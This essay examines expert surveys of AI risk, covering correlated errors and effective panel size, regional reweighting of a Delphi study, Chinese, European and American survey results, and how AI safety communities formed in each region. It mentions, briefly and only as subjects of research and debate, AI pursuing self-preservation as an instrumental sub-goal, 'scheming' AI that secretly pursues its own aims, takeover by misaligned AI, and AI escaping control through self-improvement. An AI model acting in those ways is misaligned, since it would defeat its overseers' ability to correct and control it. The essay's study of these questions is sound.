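A larger panel gives a more reliable average only if its members make different mistakes, because averaging cannot cancel an error that they share. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent opinions that would be as informative as the panel.

Suppose that each of n experts gives an estimate whose error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their estimates is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, which is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). An average of m fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

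m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For the Delphi study, n is 272. With a correlation of 0.05, m is 272 / (1 + 271 × 0.05), or about 19, so the panel would be equivalent to about 19 independent experts. A correlation of 0.05 is weak, since it means that one expert's error accounts for only 0.25% of the variation in another's.

| Survey | Respondents | Worth if ρ = 0.01 | Worth if ρ = 0.05 | Worth if ρ = 0.20 |
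|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | 272 | 73 | 19 | 5 |
| UN poll | 348 | 78 | 19 | 5 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2,778 | 97 | 20 | 5 |
| UCL survey | 4,260 | 98 | 20 | 5 |

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. If the correlation ρ is 0.05, m stays below 20, so a government would learn hardly more from a survey of 4,260 people than from a survey of 272.

The real correlation between experts' errors is unknown, because nobody can measure the errors until the truth about the risk is known, but it is unlikely to be zero. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions of the AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Companies had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime, and respondents in general had revised their views in the same direction. If the 2023 forecast was nearer the truth, most respondents had shared an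 error the year before. In a Delphi study, the later rounds probably strengthen the correlation, since experts see the group's answers before they settle on their own, but those rounds may also make each answer better informed.

Shared error also affects the confidence intervals that Saeri and colleagues report. They give the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, calculated by repeatedly resampling the experts, a method that treats them as independent. About 120 experts claimed expertise on that risk. If their errors had a correlation of 0.05, they would provide about as much information as 17 independent experts, and the interval would widen to roughly 9% to 34%.

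Adding experts from a new region can help more than adding experts from the same one. Doubling the Delphi panel to 544 similar experts would raise its worth from 18.7 independent experts to 19.3. Keeping the panel at 272 but drawing half of it from a second community would raise its worth to about 35 in the best case, where the two communities' errors are unrelated. Experts in Beijing who trained in California and read the same English-language papers as their American colleagues would add less, because they would share many of the same errors.

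### What a different regional balance would change

Reweighting estimates how far a result could move if the regions had different shares, without new respondents. Asia makes up 8.1% of the Delphi experts whose region is known. Suppose its share rose to 40%, a little above China's present share of NeurIPS authors, and every Asian expert put the chance of catastrophe at zero. No other assumption about the Asian experts would lower the results more.

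If the Asian experts answered zero, the average of the other 91.9% must have been the panel's average divided by 0.919. Those other experts have a weight of 60% in the new panel, so each panel average is multiplied by 0.6/0.919, or about 0.65. The last column of the table makes a milder assumption, that the Asian experts' average was half the panel's.

| Risk, without new safeguards | Published average | Asia at 40%, rating zero | Asia at 40%, rating half the average |
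|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 14.0% | 17.8% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 10.8% | 13.7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.4% | 10.6% |

Four of the five risks that the panel judged most severe stay above 10% even in the extreme case, while the fifth, false information, drops below 10%. Any risk with a published average above 15.3% would stay above 10% in that case. Even if every Asian expert answered zero, Asia's share would have to reach 57% for dangerous capabilities to fall to 10%.

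The 10% line has no special significance. Saeri and colleagues call it a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes in the severity scale could push individual risks across it. A minister who would act on a 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information would presumably not ignore an 8.4% chance. The count of 18 risks above 10% is less reliable than the individual estimates, because a modest change in the panel could move several risks below 10%, even though none of them would then look safe.

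Real Asian experts would not all answer zero, and they might well give higher answers than the rest, as respondents educated in Asia did in the AI Impacts survey. If their estimate for dangerous capabilities were one and a half times the panel's average, raising their share of the panel to 40% would increase the result from 21.5% to 25.2%. An unbalanced panel can therefore understate a risk as easily as overstate it.

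The calculation relies on three assumptions that the published figures cannot confirm:

- The region of 61 experts is unknown. If none of them was in Asia, the worst case for dangerous capabilities would be 13.8%. If all of them were, it would be 18.1%, because the present figure would already include many Asian answers.
- Asia's share is the same for every risk. Different people rated each one, about 120 for dangerous capabilities and 71 for false information. At 8.1%, only about six of the 71 would be Asian, and reweighting would give those six people 40% of the say.
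- The other experts would have answered as they did. In a Delphi study that is doubtful, because a panel with many more Asian members would have produced different comments in the early rounds, and these might have changed other people's minds.

Comparing the ratings by region would provide evidence about Asian experts in place of a guess. Saeri and colleagues do not report this comparison in the paper or its 14 supplementary files, although they suggest reweighting the sample in future work. Their data are public, so other researchers could make the comparison if the files record each expert's region. The results would be informative for North America and Europe but weak for Asia.

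Reweighting would be close to meaningless for Africa. If Africa were given its 17% share from the UN poll, each of the study's two African experts would count as much as 18 ordinary panel members, and the result would depend heavily on two people's opinions. Organisers would have to recruit more African experts, as the UN did, before reweighting could show what they think.

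## Do experts in China, Europe and the United States judge AI risks differently?

A better-balanced panel gives different advice only if experts from the added regions judge AI risks differently. Few surveys can show whether they do, because organisers rarely put the same questions to experts from several regions and publish the answers by region. Three large surveys of machine-learning researchers, in 2016, 2019 and 2023, did both. All three grouped respondents mainly by where they took their first degree, so the "Asian" group includes many who now work in North America or Europe.

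In these surveys, researchers educated in Asia expected powerful AI sooner than those educated in North America, and their estimates of extinction risk were no lower. Chinese-educated and American-educated researchers disagreed sharply about how much to trust Chinese institutions, but only moderately about which risks matter. Surveys in China used different questions, and their results on extinction vary widely.

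### When human-level AI might arrive

The best-known regional gap comes from the first AI Impacts survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 researchers, 21% of the authors contacted from two leading conferences. Respondents with a first degree from Asia saw an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those with a first degree from North America saw an even chance within 74 years. The figures were 28 years for China and 76 years for the United States, the two countries with the most respondents.

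The gap varied greatly with the question. The same respondents estimated when machines would be able to take over particular jobs:

| Median years from 2016 until machines can do the job | First degree in Asia | In Europe | In North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| All occupations | 104 | 131 | 169 |

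Asian and North American respondents gave almost the same date for when AI would automate truck driving. European respondents gave the earliest date for the automation of AI research. Regional differences were largest for distant and abstract events, about which respondents had little evidence.

Seniority does not explain the gap. Grace and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for each person's years in research, citations, gender and question format. North Americans still put the date nearly three times as far away as Asians did, and Europeans about 1.7 times as far. Asking for a date instead of a probability changed the answers by a factor of only 1.4. Region mattered more than answer format here, which is rare, although switching from tasks to occupations moved the combined forecast further still, from 45 years to 122.

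The gap shrank from 44 years in the 2016 survey to 11 in the 2023 survey, which had eight times as many respondents. However, the 2016 figure compares people educated in Asia with North Americans alone, while the 2023 figure compares them with everyone else. Forecasts had also become earlier overall, and by 2023 the combined date was only 24 years away, which left little room for a gap as large as the one in 2016.

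An 11-year difference is no larger than the amount by which the same people's forecasts can change in a few years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on the 2019 survey, compared the forecasts of researchers who had also answered in 2016. Their combined date moved from 2062 in the earlier survey to 2076 in the later one, though the group was so small that the change may be due to chance.

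In the early 2010s, Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), asking when there would be an even chance that machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2050 both among members of the Greek AI association and among a group of the world's most-cited AI authors. Among people who had attended conferences on general AI, it was 2040. The forecasts therefore differed more by conference than by country, at least in the case of Greece.

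### How likely extinction is

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents educated in Asia gave a median probability of 10% to AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% both for those educated in Europe and for those educated in North America.

The doubling is weaker evidence of a regional difference than it looks. People tend to choose round numbers such as 5% or 10% when they estimate small probabilities, so a modest shift in a group's opinions can double its median. On the survey's question about the whole range of outcomes, the median for the worst category was 5% in every region. The Asian group gave more weight to good outcomes than the North Americans did, with medians of 15% for extremely good and 30% for good on balance, compared with 10% and 25%.

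Researchers educated in Asia were more hopeful about AI's benefits than those educated in North America and at least as worried about extinction. A panel with more of them would probably not dismiss catastrophic risk as a Western concern, but it might emphasize the benefits more.

### Which problems matter most, and whom to trust

The 2019 survey covered a wider range of concerns. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports answers from 524 researchers, 17% of those contacted. Each respondent saw five issues drawn at random from a list of 13 and rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage each one, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very). They then rated their trust in five organisations on a similar scale.

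Europeans were the most concerned about AI-assisted surveillance, averaging 2.81, against 2.52 for North Americans and 2.39 for Asians. Asians gave the most importance to making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, averaging 2.51, against 2.23 for Europeans and 2.18 for North Americans. This issue is the closest on the list to the concerns of AI safety researchers.

The table compares researchers with American first degrees to those with Chinese ones. The last column shows the standard deviation, calculated from the published standard errors and group sizes. It measures how far individual answers typically lie from their group's average.

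| Rating from 0 to 3 | US degree | Chinese degree | Gap | Spread within a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of preventing critical AI failures | 2.57 | 2.58 | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| Importance of safe AI aligned with human values | 2.19 | 2.53 | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Importance of reducing risks from US–China competition | 1.90 | 2.26 | 0.36 | 0.7 |
| Importance of limiting surveillance | 2.50 | 2.10 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
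| Trust in the US government | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Trust in the Chinese company Tencent | 0.54 | 1.59 | 1.05 | 0.6 |
| Trust in the Chinese government | 0.14 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 0.5 |

The gaps in trust in Chinese institutions are too large to be sampling error. The gap on aligned AI falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and chance alone would produce one or two gaps this large among 13 issues. The averages are also rough, because each is based on 14 to 43 people.

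Trust in other bodies varied much less. Both groups rated their trust in intergovernmental research organisations modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, at about 2.1, and their trust in the United Nations at between 1.7 and 1.9. Researchers from the two countries might therefore accept the same international assessor even though they disagree about each other's governments.

Most of the Chinese-educated respondents had left China. Zhang and colleagues received so few answers from people doing research there that they left those answers out of some of the results. The survey therefore cannot show what researchers in China think, and emigrants may trust Western institutions more than their colleagues who stayed do.

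### Surveys carried out in China

Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has led two of the surveys of people in China. The first, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), ran from May to July 2021, before ChatGPT was released. It collected 1,032 valid questionnaires, about 300 of them from AI scholars and developers. About 68% of respondents thought strong AI, defined as AI at or above human level, would pose an existential risk to humanity, but 77% thought people should develop it.

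The sample also included 63 scholars with honours from Chinese AI and computing societies. Of these, 72% saw an existential risk, close to the figure for the whole sample. Respondents who worked outside AI were more convinced of the danger than those who worked in it. The organisers spread the questionnaire partly through their own WeChat contacts, which may have drawn in people who shared their interests.

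Zeng and Sun also suggest that Chinese respondents expect strong AI later than foreign experts do, but the comparison they cite does not show this. They compare the 89% of Chinese respondents who chose a date up to and including "after 2120" with a foreign survey that reached 90% at around 2109. Because "after 2120" covers every later date, the 89% are all the respondents who chose any date. The most popular choice was 2050, earlier than the combined forecast of 2060 in the 2019 survey of conference authors.

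Zeng's second survey followed a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance reported the answers of 566 people in *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). A third supported some form of pause, 31% opposed it and 30% thought it would not work, but 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public-facing services. Among respondents who worked on large models, 46% opposed a pause but 81% supported such a framework.

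*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China. It found that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. Only 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of extinction, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But 85% wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61% doubted that AI would develop safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

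The Chinese students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, but this is weak evidence of a distinctively Chinese view. American adults ranked AI last too when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them nearly the same question. The Chinese students also put existential risk second among their concerns about AI, behind surveillance and loss of privacy. Someone can think AI is less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction and still consider extinction one of the worst things AI could do.

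The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that about 40% of respondents agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That is more than twice the 17% in Beijing, but the questions differ. A student can agree with the statement while thinking extinction very unlikely.

These surveys covered students, the public and a few hundred specialists, and all predate the models of 2025 and 2026. The 2024 University College London survey may be a better source, since about 340 of its respondents worked in China, more than the total number of AI specialists in Zeng and Sun's sample.

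### American and European experts

In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56% of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the American public. Among the experts, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected a positive effect. With a gap of 27 percentage points between people in the same profession and country, the phrase "the American expert view" can mislead.

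Zhang and colleagues had found a similar gap between experts and the public. On their scale from 0 to 3, American adults rated the importance of managing risks from US–China competition at 2.52, while machine-learning researchers rated it at 1.77. This difference of 0.75 is about twice the gap between Chinese-educated and American-educated researchers on the same question. American adults gave the United Nations a trust score of 1.06, compared with 1.74 from the researchers.

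There is less evidence on European experts. They appear mostly as a subgroup in surveys designed around other questions, and those surveys group together countries as different as Greece and Britain. In the 2019 survey, European experts differed most clearly on surveillance, where their average was 0.71 higher than that of Chinese-educated researchers, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

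### Explanations for the gaps

National mood is the most obvious possible explanation. In a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. An Ipsos survey found a gap in 2022 as well, with figures of 78% and 35%. New Savanna's blog post *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes the KPMG figures from a New York Times article, *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). The article suggests that the gap may come from how each country uses AI and how its leaders talk about it.

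Public opinion in China may be less uniform than these polls imply. *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, notes that 20% of Chinese respondents answered "don't know" about AI in the 2019 World Risk Poll. People can also welcome AI in general but distrust a particular use of it. In another study, 17% of Chinese respondents supported private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 30% of Americans.

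Public optimism could explain why Asian-educated researchers gave more weight to good outcomes in 2023. It cannot explain why their estimate of extinction risk was at least as high as other researchers', since optimism should have lowered it. Pew's figures also show that American experts do not share the public mood in their own country.

Translation affects comparisons between Chinese and Western surveys. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used the Chinese term for "frontier AI". Zeng and Sun asked about "strong AI", and 76% of their respondents in AI thought it was achievable. In another survey, only half of the students in Beijing agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than people. Some of the difference surely comes from the wording, but the two surveys were also three years apart and had different kinds of respondents. Translation is a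 poor explanation for the regional gaps found in 2016, 2019 and 2023, because people from every region answered the same questionnaire.

Career stage has shown little effect in the available tests, although students and senior scholars face different risks and have read different things. Neither time in the field nor citations made a significant difference to forecasts in 2016 or 2023. In Zeng and Sun's survey, scholars with honours differed from the whole sample by four points on existential risk, which is within the margin of error for such a small group.

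Respondents in China might also hide opinions that could get them into trouble. The students in Beijing had to give a WeChat ID to receive a payment of a few yuan, so some may have doubted that their answers were anonymous. Corvino and Li note that the strong support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matches the government's position. Yet majorities of Americans also favour regulation, ranging from 55% to 82% across questions. More students ranked surveillance first among AI risks than any other risk. Because that is an awkward answer in a country with an extensive surveillance system, it suggests that many of them answered frankly.

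Chinese experts also seem to be allowed to warn about extinction. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI will pose a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, has called for attention to existential risks. MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, campaigns against the development of superhuman AI and has a reason to look for Chinese allies, but Zeng has also made the case in the state press. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked him why safety should come first. If political pressure affects experts' answers about extinction, it may not always make them more reassuring.

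Familiarity with AI safety arguments is a better-supported explanation of disagreement among experts in general. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about 10% of those contacted. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research and how much they agreed with nine statements about risk. One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

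The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Answers fell into two clusters, one from people who saw AI as a tool that its users can switch off and the other from people who saw it as a potential agent with drives of its own. Asked if they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.27, industry staff 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57.

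The link between familiarity and concern does not show which causes the other. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the question also gave a higher median extinction risk, 9% compared with 5% for those who had not. Harvard students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to support the extinction statement, but in Zeng and Sun's survey people who worked in AI were less convinced of the danger than everyone else. Technical knowledge of AI seems to be a poor substitute for knowledge of the safety arguments.

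Unfamiliarity could explain a gap between China and the West only if Chinese researchers knew the arguments less well and worried less as a result. The Asian-educated researchers in the 2023 survey did not worry less, so familiarity is more useful for explaining disagreements between researchers in the same city.

### Gaps between regions and within them

In the 2019 survey, Chinese-educated researchers rated the importance of safe and aligned AI 0.34 higher than American-educated researchers did, a gap about half the typical spread within each group. If answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese-educated researcher would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen American-educated one about 64 times out of 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. The same calculation gives about 96 for trust in the Chinese government, so country of education predicts answers to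 that question well.

Estimates of extinction risk show the same pattern. The regional medians in 2023 differed by five percentage points, while the middle half of all respondents' estimates spanned 19 points. Within China, 68% of respondents in one survey saw AI as a threat to humanity's survival, compared with 17% in another. That gap is far larger than the gap between any two regions in the international surveys, though much of it must come from differences in the questions and respondents.

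The main exception is forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, which differed by continent, at least in 2016. A government advised only by North American researchers at that time would have heard that human-level AI was a lifetime away, while advisers educated in Asia would have said it was 30 years away.

Differences between professions are larger than most of these regional gaps. On whether people overstate catastrophic risks, Field's safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points on a five-point scale, about 1.4 times the typical spread of answers. The safety group had only about ten members, so its average is uncertain. Even so, replacing ten American academics on a panel with ten safety researchers from the same city would probably change the panel's view of catastrophic risk more than replacing them with ten academics educated in China.

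## How the expert communities in the United States and Britain, China and Europe formed

Surveys suggest that experts' professions and their familiarity with AI safety arguments often explain more of their disagreement over AI risk than their countries do. Those arguments reached each region by a different route. In the United States and Britain, private donors paid for a community devoted to AI safety before most universities took the subject seriously. In China, a few senior academics who already advised the government took up the subject. In Europe, the European Commission convened a panel that started from fundamental rights. Western and Chinese scientists have since drafted several statements together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

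### The United States and Britain

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI about 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers credit his essays and his long Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field. Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Stuart Russell at Berkeley then brought the subject to other academics. Bostrom published a much-discussed paper in 2003 about an AI whose harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips leads to disaster, and Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016. Most academics still dismissed the field as "very fringe" until quite recently, according to David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal.

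Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University studied this community for *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). Ahmed had earlier done fieldwork in Beijing on China's social credit system, according to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. The team argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", with its own values and its own ways of producing knowledge. The founding ideas come from effective altruism, from the study of existential risk and from longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should count heavily in today's decisions. Ahmed and colleagues analysed four sites where the community forms:

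- Web forums and career advice. The team imagines a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums, and takes a job building language models while reading safety papers in the evenings.
- Forecasting, in which members estimate how AI will develop and when.
- Safety research, which members often post on their own forums first.
- Prize competitions, which pay people to work on problems that the community considers important.

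Ahmed and colleagues call these practices mutually reinforcing. For example, a forecast that human-level AI is near makes a career in safety look urgent, and people who choose that career write the next round of research. Members also take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the community a lasting voice in debates about AI.

Donors have made much of this possible. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which distributed the money of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, financed many organisations and projects that spread these ideas. It dissolved when FTX went bankrupt later that year. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype,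 and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, pay for grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million to which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tallinn and several foundations contributed.

Newcomers usually enter through training programmes that the same circle of donors supports. One of them, MATS, pairs beginners with mentors. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its acceptance rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. Personal connections matter too, because many members live and socialise together in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone the team already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. To join the AI Alignment Forum,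 a selective discussion site, researchers must first win the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally.

The community's links to government are mainly through people. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The influence these links bring is harder to establish. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, pointed to a bipartisan US Senate roadmap that earned headlines for its focus on innovation but also had a section on safeguarding against AI risks.

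Ahmed and colleagues are most concerned with how the community turns shared moral convictions into technical advice. Longtermism can strongly affect priorities. Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.01% probability and would prevent a trillion future lives. The expected loss is then 100 million lives, more than almost any present harm could cause. A donor who accepts this calculation will fund work on extinction first. The grants pay people to study extinction and publish on it, so officials looking for evidence on AI risk find a large literature on that subject. A donor who gave future lives little weight could accept the same probability and fund work on biased hiring software instead.

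The community's outlook also affects what people mean by "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found that safety researchers often talk as if the field were about catastrophes from future systems. They argued that the field should instead include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, because this definition would put work on bias, misinformation and privacy on an equal footing.

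### Does the community's origin explain its worries?

Scientists voiced the central worry long before the donors arrived. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly efficient machines could lead to "the catastrophe" of machine dominance. Alan Turing had speculated about machine intelligence a decade earlier. These precedents show that the idea does not depend on effective altruism, but they are little evidence of how likely or urgent the danger is. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, most thinking about human-level AI remained extremely speculative until about 2000.

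Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are stronger examples because they made their careers in mainstream neural network research and understood the technology well. However, both became prominent in the debate in 2023, after the community had spent two decades developing its arguments, so they may already have known its ideas even though they were outside its institutions. The 2023 AI Impacts survey also found concern among researchers who had thought little about the subject.

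The community is less uniform than critics suggest. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 safety experts the same questions about how human-level AI might arrive and go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more opposed it than the interviewer had expected. Members also quarrel about money. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the popularity of one research method, mechanistic interpretability, to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". His complaint shows that members can dissent, but it also supports the claim that funders influence what the field studies.

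Defenders of the community's closed habits argue that openness is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the London research group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in frontier AI. Effective altruist donors dominate the field partly because they arrived early and US federal agencies had little appetite for alignment research. These are good reasons for the community to have grown as it did, but they don't address a criticism that Transformer quotes from a paper on "scheming" AI, meaning AI that secretly pursues its own aims. The criticism is that a small set of overlapping authors, who already believed that very powerful AI was near, had written most of the alarming studies and might over-interpret their results. As a remedy, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes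 a code of conduct that would require researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims.

### China

Singer, Elmgren and Guest drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). They date concern about catastrophic risk among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s at the latest. In 2021 an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. The government's first binding rules, however, were mainly about "content security", which means keeping AI output from undermining the information environment that the Communist Party manages.

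Most of the people who brought catastrophic risk into Chinese policy debates already held senior positions:

- Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, heads a computer science institute at Tsinghua University that supplies staff to leading AI start-ups. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity had found a way to create a much more powerful species and that without action "we are going to be eliminated".
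- Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.
- Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet, chaired the body that wrote the 2021 norms.
- Zeng Yi, who led two of the Chinese surveys on AI risk, sits on a national committee on AI governance. Zeng, Guan and colleagues have proposed red lines to prevent existential risks from AI.
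- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks on AI with American think tanks.

Academics are a main channel for policy ideas in China, and university presidents are generally party officials. People therefore gain influence over AI policy by rising through universities and official committees, whereas members of the American community could build a career on forums and private grants. The Chinese route gives experts better access to leaders but makes it riskier for them to stray far from national objectives.

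Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, convenes safety discussions in China and explains Chinese debates to foreigners. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, joined the writing team of the International AI Safety Report. The Carnegie Council's 2024 podcast *The State of AI Safety in China*, which featured Ng and Brian Tse, presented China's progress on safety as much more advanced than foreigners generally realise. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, reported that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the party's Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI systems could escape control by repeatedly improving themselves. Concordia wants China and the West to cooperate on safety, so it has reason to highlight signs that China takes safety seriously.

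The campaign for a Chinese safety institute began after Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea when the US-based physicist Max Tegmark raised it. The next month, the party leadership met and set the goal of a system to supervise AI safety. The official explanation of this goal mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, but the government avoided choosing among them. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Fu presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing universities, laboratories and government research centres with its address at Tsinghua.

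CnAISDA seems to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute began with £50 million a year and over 100 people. CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, and its website is only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably supports the association mainly because it wants a place in international discussions. They add that people who worry about catastrophic risk remain a minority in Chinese AI policy, which concentrates on growth. Xue's institute at Tsinghua also treats safety as one of several aims, and its report *From Consensus to Action* focuses on development, security and fairness, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's summary.

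China's president has since adopted some of the community's language. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in MIRI's translation. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, called this Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. She doubted that the leadership means the same thing by the term as Western safety researchers do, since an essay in the party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgment and power. Two months later CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

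China also founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai that July, with 29 members including Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The organisation gives Chinese experts a way to reach developing countries without going through the Western-led safety institutes.

### Europe

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, after an open call for applications. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired it. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) started from the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and Charter and set out seven requirements for AI systems, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and non-discrimination. The Commission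 drew on this work when it prepared the AI Act.

A rights-based assessment focuses on who has been wronged. If a biased system rejects a job applicant, it violates that person's rights, even if it affects few people and greatly benefits others. Longtermists who add up expected losses can rank a small chance of extinction above thousands of such cases. European experts can therefore agree with a Californian colleague about what a model might do and still recommend different priorities to governments.

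The European group also considered advanced AI. Tallinn, the donor to AI safety research, was a member, and the final guidelines included a short passage on possible longer-term concerns. According to a footnote, some people counted superintelligence among these concerns, while many others thought this unrealistic. Industry's influence caused a sharper dispute. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that only four of the 52 members were ethicists. He had helped draft red lines for uses that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens, but the group softened them into "critical concerns".

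Technical safety groups more like those in London have since appeared on the continent. One is the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in France. It joined the Paris Peace Forum (2026) in consulting researchers and funders in ten countries about AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and about who pays for research to anticipate them. The French government has been more reserved. When it announced its AI institute in January 2025, it did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control, according to Singer and colleagues.

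Some recent work combines the two traditions. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, where participants discussed red lines in seven areas, including loss of control and biological weapons as well as children's safety, human rights and justice. The Future Society notes that not every participant supported the specific red lines.

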